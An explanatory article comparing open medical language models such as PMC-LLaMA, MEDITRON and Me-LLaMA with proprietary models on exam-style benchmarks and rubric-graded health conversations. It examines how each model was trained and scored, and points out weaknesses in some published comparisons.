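# Open medical language models such as PMC-LLaMA compared with proprietary models for clinical question answering

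## What are open and proprietary medical models, and how are they tested?

A medical language model is a computer program that writes answers to health questions asked in ordinary language. Proprietary models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, belong to companies that sell access over the internet, while anyone can download an open model. A group in Shanghai released an early open model, PMC-LLaMA, in 2023 after training a general model further on medical papers and textbooks. Researchers have since built many more open models and compared them with proprietary ones, at first on exam questions and lately on written conversations as well.

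### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. To write an answer, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, and PMC-LLaMA has 13 billion of them. Anyone with the file of weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

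Pretraining sets the weights. Developers feed the program a huge body of text and penalize it at each token according to how little probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *PMC-LLaMA*, write the penalty, or loss, in its standard form:

L = −Σ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Here uᵢ is the i-th token and p is the probability the model gave it. If a sentence ends in "penicillin" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. It doesn't check whether a sentence is true, which is one reason models produce hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported).

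Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model. In continued pretraining, developers keep the pretraining loss but change the text, such as to medical journals. In instruction tuning, they train on pairs of requests and good responses and count the loss only on the response, so that the model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it with similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here, a medical model is any language model that has been further trained on medical text or tasks.

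### What a hospital can do with each kind

With an open-weight model, a hospital can download the weights and run them on its own machines with no outside connection. It can keep the same version for years and, if the licence allows, retrain the model on its own notes. It can also inspect the weights, but they are billions of numbers that are very hard to interpret, and it cannot see the text the model was trained on. The makers of a fully open model publish the training data and code along with the weights, so the hospital, or more realistically a university it works with, can search the data for errors or repeat the training.

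A hospital can use a proprietary (or closed) model only by sending text to the owner's service and getting text back. It can retrain the model only if the owner sells that as a service, and it cannot freeze a version. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *From Small to Large* that providers update hosted models without notice. For that reason, they logged the exact identifier and time of every call in their comparison of fourteen models.

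The same company may offer both open and proprietary models. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Luna as a closed model but gives away the weights of GPT-OSS, and Google keeps Gemini closed but publishes MedGemma, a medical model. Using an open-weight model does not by itself keep a hospital's data in-house. Nananukul and Kejriwal accessed all fourteen models in their study, including the open ones, through outside hosting services. A hospital that did the same would be sending its questions to an outside company, just as it would with GPT.

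A model that is free to download can still be too large for a user's hardware. At two bytes per weight, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 18 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and would need 3.2 terabytes. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) compared 61 models on 30 medical tests in *Medmarks*. They ran the open models on a single server with at most eight Nvidia H100 processors, which could not hold the full DeepSeek file. Rounding each weight to fewer digits makes the file smaller, and they found that using 8 bits per weight was harmless, while using 4 bits caused a small but consistent loss.

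### Why people wanted open models

Identifiable health information generally cannot leave an institution's control, so Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that clinical teams can often use only systems that run on the hospital's own premises. They expect the greatest benefit in rural and community hospitals, which have small budgets and few specialists.

Open models are not always cheaper to use than proprietary ones. In tests from September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $3.29 per thousand correct answers from the proprietary GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.32 from the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was about one percentage point less accurate. But MedGemma 27B, also open, cost them $7.69 through a small hosting company. These are rental prices. A hospital that runs its own model pays for hardware and staff instead, and whether that is cheaper depends a good deal on how many questions it has.

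The third reason was secrecy. Wu and colleagues complained in 2023 that OpenAI had not disclosed how it built or trained the GPT models. They relied on the common presumption that ChatGPT had about 175 billion parameters, and they would not call their own comparison with it completely fair. More seriously, secrecy makes it hard to check for contamination. If test questions were in the training data, a model's score may partly reflect memory. Outsiders can search the training data of fully open models for those questions, but not that of proprietary models or most open-weight models.

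### Exam questions

Most comparisons between the two camps rest on three sets of multiple-choice questions, and the score is simply the percentage right.

MedQA is the best-known test. Jin, Pan and colleagues, in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), collected 12,723 English questions from real and mock versions of the US medical licensing examination (USMLE) and set 1,273 aside for testing. They removed one wrong option from each question, leaving four. In a typical question, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days, after unprotected sex on a holiday. His urine contains white blood cells, but nothing grows from it in culture. The options are the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the disease lupus. The correct answer is chlamydia. The best program in 2020 answered 36.7% of the test questions correctly. In September 2026, Nananukul and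 Kejriwal reported that the two best models they tested scored 94.7%.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for those exams. The questions are short, averaging about 13 tokens against 117 in MedQA, and tend to test recall of single facts. The answers to the 6,150 official test questions are not public, so researchers commonly report results on the 4,183 development questions or on a sample of them.

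PubMedQA is closer to a reading test. Its questions are the titles of research papers, and the model must answer yes, no or maybe after reading the abstract with its conclusion removed (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019). One question is whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The abstract gives rates of 16% with statins and 33% without, and the correct answer is yes. The test set has 500 questions.

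Most of the human scores published alongside these results come from *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022).

| Test | Questions | Score without any knowledge | Human pass mark | Human "expert" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 25% (guessing) | 60% | 87% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 (development set) | 25% (guessing) | 50% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 55.2% (always "yes") | none | 78% |

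The last column mixes three kinds of figure. The 90% is the average mark that Pal and colleagues give for "merit candidates", the strong performers in the Indian exams. The 78% is the score of one medical degree candidate who answered without seeing the conclusions; a second annotator, who could see them, reached 90.4%. Liévin and colleagues also list the 87% for a separate set of USMLE questions, which suggests that it is a general yardstick for the exam and not a mark that doctors earned on MedQA's own 1,273 items. A MedQA score above 87% is therefore not enough to call a model better than doctors.

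Small gaps between models may be due to chance. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. The 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points for a model scoring 90% on MedQA and about 3.5 points for one scoring 80% on PubMedQA. The 95% interval for Nananukul and Kejriwal's best PubMedQA score, 81.6%, extends down to 78.0%, the human score.

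The way a test is prompted can affect the score more than the choice of model. A zero-shot test gives the model only the question, while a few-shot test adds some worked examples. In the 2023 revision of their paper, Liévin and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B, an open-weight general model released that year, on MedQA. It scored 43.4%, a clear fail, when asked zero-shot for the answer alone. With five examples and an instruction to reason step by step, it scored 57.4%, and a majority vote over fifty such attempts reached 62.5%, a pass. Developers now train models to reason, so current models often do so at length without being told to. Many also have a thinking mode that testers can switch on or off, so a 2026 score is hard to interpret without knowing that setting.

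Scores also depend on how answers are marked. In early trials, Warner and colleagues found that their software failed right answers when the model ignored the required format, which small models and medically fine-tuned ones did most often. They rewrote the marking code to accept the letter, the full text of the option, or both. Where older studies used stricter marking, some of the shortfall they found in open medical models may reflect formatting errors rather than wrong answers.

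Because the best models now score near the maximum on MedQA, researchers have turned to harder tests. MedXpertQA takes difficult questions from licensing and specialist exams. Models in the Medmarks comparison averaged about 24% on it, their lowest average on any multiple-choice test in that comparison, though later in 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 71% on the text-only questions. JAMA Clinical Challenge uses cases published in the medical journal JAMA and asks for the diagnosis or the next step in care. Researchers also use two lesser-known sets, MedBullets, which has about 300 cases written for students preparing for the US exams, and NEJM AI QA, which has translated questions from Israel's 2022 specialist boards.

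### Conversations graded by rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does not offer four answer options, because patients do not supply them. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, most of them from the patient's side, and the model being tested writes the next reply. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward things a good reply should contain, and negative points punish errors and harmful advice. A second language model checks the reply against each criterion.

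HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that OpenAI picked because leading models did badly on them. HealthBench Professional, from 2026, is a separate set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while trying out a chat assistant for clinicians. In about a third of them, the physician was trying to draw out a bad answer.

The score for one conversation is the sum of the points for every criterion met, negative ones included, divided by the sum of the positive points on offer. Here is an invented example. A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can use ibuprofen for a toothache. The rubric reads:

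- +8: warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding
- +5: suggests paracetamol as the usual alternative, within dose limits
- +4: asks about any current bleeding or bruising
- +3: advises seeing a dentist
- −9: states that a short course of ibuprofen is safe for him

The positive points add up to 20. A reply that gives the warning, suggests paracetamol and mentions the dentist earns 16 points and scores 16/20 = 0.80. A second reply suggests paracetamol and the dentist but adds that a few days of ibuprofen would be fine. It earns 5 + 3 − 9 = −1 and scores −1/20 = −0.05, because the penalty for the dangerous ibuprofen advice outweighs the points for the two good suggestions. The same penalty would lower the score less on a rubric with more positive points, so a respectable average can still include replies that no doctor would approve.

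The test score is the average over all conversations, but published methods differ in how they treat negative scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows a single conversation to score below zero, while the pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises any negative score to zero before averaging. If the two invented scores above were a model's whole test, the first method would give 0.375 and the second 0.40. The second method lowers the score less when a model that is usually good is occasionally harmful.

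Longer replies also tend to meet more criteria. HealthBench Professional corrects for length, and *InclusionMed* (2026) applies this correction before averaging, but some developers publish uncorrected scores. The grader varies too. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 for the original HealthBench, while Warner and colleagues switched to the smaller GPT-5 mini because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive. HealthBench scores from different papers may therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the models, so the safest comparisons are between models that one team ran with the same grader.

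## How was PMC-LLaMA built, and what did its own experiments show?

PMC-LLaMA came out about two years before HealthBench, and its makers judged it mostly by MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. They took LLaMA, a general open-weight model that Meta had released in February 2023, and trained it further in two stages, first on medical papers and textbooks (continued pretraining) and then on medical questions and conversations (instruction tuning). Their paper reports that the finished model, with 13 billion parameters, surpassed ChatGPT, which is true of its average score on the three tests. In the same paper, LLaMA without the extra training on medical papers and textbooks also beat ChatGPT on that average, once the group had tuned it on the practice questions that come with each test.

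### Four models with similar names

Wu and colleagues released four models between April and September 2023. An epoch is one pass through a chosen body of training text.

| Release date | Model | Further training of LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | PMC-LLaMA 7B | papers, five epochs |
| 1 May | PMC-LLaMA 7B, second version | papers, ten epochs |
| 1 May | MedLLaMA 13B | papers and textbooks |
| 1 September | PMC-LLaMA 13B | MedLLaMA 13B plus instruction tuning |

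The 7B models had no instruction tuning. Wu and colleagues advised people to fine-tune the April model for a particular task rather than question it directly. They also warned that it might put citation numbers in its replies, because it had trained on papers full of them. "PMC-LLaMA" without a size usually means the 13B model from September, as it does here.

The September PMC-LLaMA model was based on the first LLaMA, as *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* and the comparison table in *Me-LLaMA*, a paper on a later medical model, correctly state. Some researchers believe it was a version of Llama 2, Meta's second release. For example, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists it among models with a Llama 2 "backbone". But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and the group made the September model from MedLLaMA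 13B, which had come out in May. The PMC-LLaMA paper includes Llama 2 only as a competitor. Subtracting Llama 2's score from PMC-LLaMA's therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the medical training, because PMC-LLaMA was built on a different base model.

### Papers and textbooks

The papers came from S2ORC, a public collection of academic articles. The group kept those with an identifier from PubMed Central (PMC), a free archive of biomedical papers, which left about 4.8 million papers containing 75 billion tokens. The group also gathered 30,000 medical textbooks containing 4 billion tokens.

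For this stage, which the paper calls knowledge injection, the group kept the ordinary pretraining loss, which weights every token equally. A sentence about a study's funding therefore counts as much as one about a drug dose. But the developers could control how often each kind of text appeared. They regarded textbooks as the better source of basic medical knowledge and papers as the source of the newest findings, and they thought a general model needed the basics more. So they filled each training batch (the text processed between two adjustments of the model's weights) with books, papers and general text in the ratio 15:4:1. They included the general text to help the model retain what it had already learned.

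Textbooks therefore made up three quarters of each batch, although they held only about 5% of the medical tokens. The group defined an epoch as one pass through the books and trained for five epochs. The paper doesn't give the number of paper tokens this involved, but it is easy to estimate if the ratio counts tokens:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of each batch | Tokens used in five epochs (calculated) |
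|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 4 billion | 75% | 5 × 4 = 20 billion |
| Papers | 75 billion | 20% | 20 × 4/15 = 5.3 billion |
| General text | not limited | 5% | 20 × 1/15 = 1.3 billion |

On this calculation, the model trained on roughly 7% of the tokens from the papers (5.3 out of 75 billion) and went through every textbook five times. The 4.8 million papers cited in the abstract are the pool the group drew from, and most of their text was probably never used in training. The *Me-LLaMA* table credits PMC-LLaMA with continued pretraining on 79 billion tokens, which is the size of the whole pool, including textbooks. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* gives too low a figure for the papers and textbooks together, 202 million tokens, which is the size of the instruction-tuning set.

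The heavy use of textbooks also limits how open the model is. Wu and colleagues published the weights, training scripts and instruction set, but their licences did not let them share the text of the books. Instead, they listed the titles and told anyone who wanted to repeat the training to buy them. PMC-LLaMA is open-weight but not fully open, because outsiders can't search three quarters of its continued-pretraining text for errors or test questions.

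### Half a million instructions

The instruction set has 202 million tokens. *Me-LLaMA* puts the number of instructions at 514,000, which would make the average one about 390 tokens long, question and response together. It contains three kinds of material:

- exam questions with an explanation of the answer, which the paper calls rationale question-answering
- conversations in which a patient describes a problem and a doctor replies
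- short questions about what a medical term means or how two terms are related, which the group made from a knowledge graph, a database of terms and the links between them

The loss looks much like the one for pretraining:

L = −Σ log p(uᵢ | I, u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Here I is the instruction, including any question and answer options, and the sum covers only the tokens of the response. One of the paper's examples asks which vitamin comes only from animal sources and gives four options. The loss for this example depends only on the probability the model gives to the words of the reply, which explains that microorganisms make vitamin B12 and that people get it from meat, fish and dairy products.

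Proprietary models wrote some of this material. The exam questions came from the training sets of the three tests, and many had an answer key but no usable explanation. So the group sent ChatGPT each question with its correct answer and asked for an analysis, using one prompt to get a single paragraph and another to get a verdict on each option. GPT-4 reworded the training instructions so that PMC-LLaMA would not learn to respond to one fixed phrase.

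This meant the group didn't have to write the explanations themselves. But ChatGPT was given the correct answer before it wrote each explanation, so it was unlikely to pick the wrong option but could still justify the right one badly.

### What each ingredient added

To see which parts of the method mattered, the group ran an ablation, training versions with and without each part and comparing their scores. Models without instruction tuning can't reliably pick an option when asked, so the group first fine-tuned those models on the training sets of the three tests.

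| Size | Medical training | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none (plain LLaMA) | 44.54 | 48.51 | 73.40 |
| 7B | papers | 44.70 | 50.54 | 69.50 |
| 7B | papers and books | 45.56 | 51.45 | 74.60 |
| 13B | none (plain LLaMA) | 45.48 | 51.42 | 76.40 |
| 13B | papers and books | 48.15 | 54.15 | 77.10 |
| 13B | the same, plus explained exam questions | 49.32 | 54.56 | 77.20 |
| 13B | the same, plus conversations | 54.43 | 55.77 | 77.00 |
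| 13B | the same, plus knowledge graph | 56.36 | 56.04 | 77.90 |

Training on papers alone did little for the 7B model. Its score rose by 0.16 points on MedQA, or two questions out of 1,273, and by 2.03 points on MedMCQA. It fell by 3.90 points on PubMedQA, which is odd because PubMedQA's questions are about research abstracts. The loss may be noise, since the margin of error at that score is about 4 points on 500 questions. However, a score of 69.5% can't come from a single run on 500 questions, where each is worth 0.2 points, so the group may have used a larger set or averaged several runs. With textbooks added, the model beat plain LLaMA on all three tests, by 1.02 to 2.94 points.

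The 13B model gained 10.88 points on MedQA, 2.67 from continued pretraining and 8.21 from instruction tuning. Of the gain from instruction tuning, 5.11 points came when the conversations were added, even though they contain no exam questions. The group credited the variety of the training material, but the model also trained on more text at that step, and the ablation doesn't separate the two explanations. On MedMCQA, which relies heavily on recall of single facts, continued pretraining contributed more than instruction tuning (2.73 points versus 1.89).

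Wu and colleagues' ablation has no run in which plain LLaMA 13B gets the full instruction set without first training on the papers and books. It therefore can't show how much of the final score of 56.36 depended on that first stage, or establish what they wrote that they had proved, that a medical model should train on medical text before instructions.

There is also some doubt about the starting point for the 8.21-point gain. An earlier version of the project's page, from Wu and colleagues, lists the same MedQA scores of 45.48 and 48.15 but labels them out-of-domain. That label would normally mean that the two models had not been trained on MedQA questions, but the paper's caption indicates that they had. If the label is right, part of the gain came from training only the final model on such questions. The same page lists lower MedQA scores labelled in-domain: 39.36 for plain LLaMA 13B and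 43.52 after continued pretraining. For the 7B model, training on papers alone raised the in-domain score from 35.66 to 40.61, a gain of 4.95 points compared with 0.16 in the paper. However, training on a test's own questions would normally raise scores, not lower them, so these figures are weak evidence either way.

### Did it surpass ChatGPT?

The paper reports an average of 64.43 for PMC-LLaMA and 54.97 for ChatGPT. PMC-LLaMA's average is an arithmetic error, since its three scores, 56.36, 56.04 and 77.9, average 63.43. Its lead is therefore about 8.5 points, all from MedMCQA and PubMedQA. On MedQA, the test closest to a clinical case, ChatGPT led by 57.0 to 56.36, a difference of about eight questions and well within the margin of error.

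The group copied ChatGPT's scores from *LMFlow* (Diao, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a fine-tuning toolkit, instead of testing it on these questions themselves, and they made two mistakes. They gave ChatGPT 44.0 on MedMCQA, but that is the score of InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. ChatGPT's score was 44.7. The second mistake favors PMC-LLaMA more. *LMFlow* lists human pass marks of 60 for MedQA and 50 for MedMCQA, but the PMC-LLaMA paper puts the 50 under MedQA and the 60 under PubMedQA. A reader of that table would think that PMC-LLaMA had passed MedQA's US licensing questions, when it was almost four points below the correct pass mark.

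Wu and colleagues did not consider the comparison with ChatGPT completely fair, because OpenAI had disclosed so little about the model. But PMC-LLaMA had an advantage too, since it had trained on the training sets of all three tests, while ChatGPT answered zero-shot. This gave PMC-LLaMA extensive practice on similar questions, though it was not contamination, because the test questions themselves were different.

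Diao and colleagues showed how much such practice helps. Plain LLaMA 7B scored 5.2% on PubMedQA, far below what it would have got by always answering "yes", mostly because it failed to answer in the required form. After fine-tuning on the training sets of PubMedQA and MedMCQA, with no continued pretraining on medical papers, the same model scored 75.1% on PubMedQA and averaged 56.5 across the three tests, against 55.2 for ChatGPT. They reported that five hours on a single Nvidia 3090, a gaming graphics card, were enough to train a medical LLaMA comparable to ChatGPT.

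The PMC-LLaMA ablation supports the same conclusion. Its two plain LLaMA models averaged 55.5 (7B) and 57.8 (13B), both above ChatGPT's 54.97. The rest of the training raised the 13B model's average by a further 5.7 points. This is a real improvement over the base model, but it supports a smaller claim than the one in the abstract.

Li and colleagues later found that the released model could reproduce some of its training questions verbatim. They prompted it with 50 tokens from the MedQA training set, and in 18.2% of cases its output matched the original for at least 30 tokens in a row. For MedMCQA the figure was 18.9%. When they fine-tuned a copy of PMC-LLaMA 13B themselves, the figures were only 3.0% and 0.01%, so training on these questions doesn't inevitably lead to this much verbatim reproduction. The finding makes the exam scores harder to interpret as a measure of medical knowledge,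 particularly if some test questions closely resemble the training ones, although it doesn't show that the model was trained on the test questions.

GPT-4, another proprietary model, was also stronger than ChatGPT at the time. In March 2023, a month before the first PMC-LLaMA, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) published GPT-4's results on the same three tests in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. The PMC-LLaMA paper cites this work but leaves GPT-4 out of its comparison. Nori, King and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and got scores rather different from those in *LMFlow*.

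| Model | Source of scores | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | Its developers | 56.36 | 56.04 | 77.9 | 63.4 |
| Plain LLaMA 13B, tuned on the training sets | PMC-LLaMA's developers | 45.48 | 51.42 | 76.4 | 57.8 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | Diao and colleagues | 57.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | Nori and colleagues | 50.82 | 50.08 | 71.6 | 57.5 |
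| GPT-4, zero-shot | Nori and colleagues | 78.87 | 69.52 | 75.2 | 74.5 |

GPT-4 beat PMC-LLaMA by 22.5 points on MedQA and 13.5 on MedMCQA with no known special preparation. OpenAI had not published its training data, so contamination is possible here too. Nori and colleagues found no signs that GPT-4 had memorized official USMLE practice material, but they noted that their method could miss it. PMC-LLaMA led GPT-4 by 2.7 points on PubMedQA, where practice had made the most difference to plain LLaMA.

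The paper's other main result, that PMC-LLaMA beat the much larger Llama 2 70B, also depended on the test conditions. The paper reported a MedQA score of 43.68% for Llama 2 70B. Liévin and colleagues got nearly the same score when they asked the model for the answer alone. When they gave it five worked examples and had it reason step by step, it scored 57.4%, slightly more than PMC-LLaMA.

These scores are now far below the best, which was 94.7% on MedQA in September 2026. By February 2024, Wu and colleagues were recommending a successor, MMedLM, as better than PMC-LLaMA even in English. Researchers still use the 7B model as a baseline. In *MedLLM* (2026), a model about seventy times smaller beat it on MedMCQA, scoring 34.9%. PMC-LLaMA 7B won on PubMedQA, 72.9% to 58.2%, but it had been fine-tuned on that test's questions.

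### Right answers with wrong explanations

The paper prints PMC-LLaMA's and ChatGPT's replies to five exam questions side by side. Both models answered all five correctly, and the researchers judged their abilities to be about equal, but the explanations are less reassuring than the answers.

One question describes a 56-year-old man with high blood pressure, fatigue and muscle cramps. His potassium is slightly low at 3.3, and his bicarbonate is high at 33 (the normal range is roughly 22 to 28). PMC-LLaMA correctly answers that he has too much aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to sodium and lose potassium and acid. But its explanation first describes the bicarbonate as low, then contradicts this by describing the condition as a metabolic alkalosis, which goes with high bicarbonate. It also explains why the man's blood pressure got worse after he took dexamethasone, a steroid,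 although neither the drug nor the episode appears in the case. ChatGPT, given the same question, described the bicarbonate as high.

Another question concerns a football player with an itchy groin rash that has not spread to the scrotum. PMC-LLaMA's answer, to examine skin scrapings for fungus, is correct. However, its explanation wrongly gives involvement of the scrotum as a distinguishing sign of this fungal infection, which usually spares the scrotum, as it did in this patient.

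Both replies would get full marks on a multiple-choice test. But a doctor using the model to check a diagnosis would also read the explanation, and might reasonably lose confidence in a correct answer or, worse, apply a false fact to the next patient. The training method may explain such errors. The model was trained to imitate explanations that ChatGPT had written to fit a known answer, and no step in the training checked an explanation against the lab values in the case.

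The group acknowledged that PMC-LLaMA was not as good in open conversation. In one example, a patient asked about a small, painless white patch that had been under the tongue for ten days. PMC-LLaMA's answer was to have a biopsy, while ChatGPT's was to watch the patch and see a dentist or doctor if it lasted beyond a couple of weeks. The group thought PMC-LLaMA's answer might overestimate the danger. It also criticized PMC-LLaMA's response to a couple with low libido for offering medicines before any everyday advice.

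In the one conversation that the group presented as a success, a teenage girl with repeated urinary infections writes that she has become allergic to all antibiotics, and PMC-LLaMA tells her to have her urine tested and then take the appropriate antibiotics. The group praised this reply as more specific than ChatGPT's, without mentioning that it conflicts with her allergies. ChatGPT had told her to discuss the allergies with a urologist and ask about treatments other than antibiotics.

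In the last example, a man whose spleen measured 17.5 centimetres on an ultrasound doubts his doctor's advice to leave it alone. PMC-LLaMA's reply was that he could have a bone marrow biopsy and a CT scan. The group preferred ChatGPT's reply, which encouraged him to trust his doctor and talk to them again. That preference is debatable, since a spleen of that size is clearly enlarged and a second opinion would be reasonable. A clearer fault in PMC-LLaMA's reply is that it reassured him his ultrasound was normal, even though the ultrasound had revealed the enlarged spleen.

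## How have later open medical models been trained?

The groups that followed PMC-LLaMA at first used a similar method. They trained Meta's newer Llama 2 on far more medical text, with practice questions mostly at the end. By 2025, many developers had switched to starting from general models that already pass medical exams. They often skip the training on medical text, and they have the model attempt medical tasks while a program scores the attempts.

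### More papers, guidelines and hospital notes

Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023), in *MEDITRON-70B*, replaced PMC-LLaMA's textbooks with papers and clinical guidelines. They trained Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters at EPFL, a Swiss university, on this mixture:

| Text | Documents | Training tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full papers | 4.9 million | 40.7 billion | 87% |
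| Abstracts of other papers | 15.7 million | 5.48 billion | 12% |
| General text | 494,000 | 420 million | 0.9% |
| Clinical guidelines | 41,000 | 107 million | 0.2% |

Including the text the EPFL group held back to monitor training, the total was 48.1 billion tokens. The new material was the guidelines, which came from 16 sources, including the World Health Organization, Britain's NICE and the Red Cross, and covered both rich and poor health systems. A guideline gives doctors recommendations based on experts' assessment of the studies, so it is closer to a clinical answer than a single paper is. But the model was trained on more than 400 tokens of papers and abstracts for every token of guideline. The group did not repeat the guidelines to give them more weight, as PMC-LLaMA's makers had done with textbooks.

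They replaced each citation with a marker plus the cited paper's title and its main author's surname, hoping the model would learn to cite accurately.

After pretraining the model on medical text, the group fine-tuned a separate copy on the training questions for each test, so the scores come from different copies. In the best setting, each copy reasoned through a question five times, and the group used the most common answer. With this method, MEDITRON-70B scored 70.2% on the four-option version of MedQA, 66.0% on MedMCQA and 81.6% on PubMedQA.

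Hernández Cano and colleagues reported that MEDITRON came within 5% of GPT-4 and within 10% of Med-PaLM 2, Google's proprietary medical model. Those figures appear to be averages over several tests, and the gap was wider on clinical cases. On MedQA, MEDITRON was 8.7 points behind GPT-4's zero-shot score and about 16 points behind Med-PaLM 2's best score of 86.5%. On PubMedQA, however, it beat GPT-4's zero-shot score after tuning on 200,000 practice questions. Its developers advised against using it in medical applications without much more adaptation and testing, including randomized controlled trials.

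The Me-LLaMA group, mainly at Yale and the University of Florida, thought that papers alone were unsuitable training text because doctors write notes in a different style. A hospital note might read "72M, CHF, SOB x3d, denies CP", meaning that a 72-year-old man with heart failure has been short of breath for three days and reports no chest pain. According to *Me-LLaMA*, only one earlier open model had been trained on such notes, and none had been trained on both notes and papers.

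The Me-LLaMA group mixed medical literature, clinical notes and general text in the ratio 15:1:4, for 129 billion tokens in all. If the ratio counts tokens, about 97 billion came from the literature, 6.5 billion from notes and 26 billion from general text. The notes came from MIMIC, a set of databases of patient records with the names removed. All the records are from one Boston hospital, so the model has learned that hospital's abbreviations and habits. Me-LLaMA is less freely available than MEDITRON, because users must sign a data use agreement before downloading it.

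Training the 70-billion-parameter version took more than 100,000 GPU hours on Nvidia A100s. Instruction tuning on 214,595 examples was a much smaller job, and the group ran it on eight GPUs. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

The group's boldest claim was that Me-LLaMA beat GPT-4 on five of eight datasets and ChatGPT on seven. As in PMC-LLaMA's comparison with ChatGPT, only the medical model had trained on each dataset's own examples. Besides exam questions, the tests included tasks such as finding drug interactions in a text and sorting documents by type, where knowing the expected labels and format helps a lot. On MedQA, the tuned 70B model scored 62.3%, more than 16 points below GPT-4's zero-shot score. The results are good evidence that a hospital with thousands of labelled examples of one narrow task could match GPT-4 on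 it in 2024, but they provide little evidence about answering clinical questions in general.

The group also gave Me-LLaMA 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. They judged the results comparable to those of ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4o did most of the marking, and one internist checked it by hand.

Four other models from these years are often included in comparisons. The information below about the data for Clinical Camel and OpenBioLLM comes from *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), a study of where language models get clinical information.

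| Model | Year | Base model | Medical training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med42 | 2023 | Llama 2 70B | instructions for medical tasks; details unpublished |
| Clinical Camel | 2023 | Llama 2 70B | shared chatbot conversations, 20,000 PubMed articles, 4,000 MedQA questions |
| BioMistral | 2024 | Mistral 7B | open-access papers from PubMed Central |
| OpenBioLLM | 2024 | Llama 3 8B and 70B | undisclosed biomedical data |

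BioMistral's developers kept to training on the text of articles. Clinical Camel's developers rewrote their articles as dialogues, to present facts to the model in the form in which it would have to use them. Two of the four teams did not disclose their data.

### Scored practice

The first MEDITRON could not be fully open because it was built on Llama 2, whose training data Meta had not published. In 2026, Mary-Anne Hartley, one of the original MEDITRON developers, and a new group of colleagues addressed this with Fully Open Meditron. The project includes a version based on Apertus, a Swiss general model whose makers released its training data and code.

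The group trained its models on example responses, including answers about invented patient cases. When it added these cases to the training mix for the 70B Apertus model, graders liked the model's free-text clinical answers better, but its MedQA score fell by 1.33 points. That drop is about 17 questions and could be chance, but other developers have had the same problem on a larger scale.

The Chinese company Baichuan changed its training method more than once. In early 2025 it pretrained Baichuan-M1 for medicine from scratch, which is the most expensive way to train a model on text. For Baichuan-M2, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters released later that year, it used reinforcement learning with two helper programs. One simulates a patient, and the other writes a rubric for judging the model's replies. The model can therefore train on any number of consultations, including ones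 where the patient leaves out something important.

Baichuan built M3 in 2026 by training separate copies of one starting model for clinical questioning, health advice and general ability, then combining what they had learned in a single model. M4, which followed within months, is an agent system (software that carries out several steps by itself) with a memory of each patient.

Developers train separate copies because improving one medical skill can weaken another. In the 2026 ConRub-Med project, reinforcement learning with rubrics raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight general model, from 9.46 to 33.17 on HealthBench Hard, which tests conversations about health. The same training lowered its accuracy on the difficult exam questions of MedXpertQA from 22.41% to 17.55%.

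### KMed-31B and its four specialists

NAVER, a South Korean internet company, built KMed-31B to avoid that trade-off and described it in November 2026. The team started from Google's Gemma 4 31B, which already scored over 93% on MedQA, and did no continued pretraining. NAVER plans to release an open-weight version but had not done so when it published the training method.

The team sorted medical tasks by what a scorer can check. An exam question or a diagnosis has a reference answer. A worried parent's message doesn't, and a scorer needs a rubric to judge the reply. They trained a specialist, meaning a separate copy of Gemma 4, for each of four tasks:

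| Specialist | Practice material | How NAVER scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 9,300 MedQA questions without the options | match with the answer |
| Multiple choice | 15,500 MedMCQA questions | match with the answer |
| Diagnosis | 13,000 published case reports | match with the diagnosis |
| Conversation | simulated consultations | rubric |

The team removed MedQA questions that make no sense without their answer options, such as those asking for the least likely cause. Some of the case reports included the diagnosis or the test that confirmed it, so the team had Google's Gemini rewrite them to leave only the symptoms and first findings.

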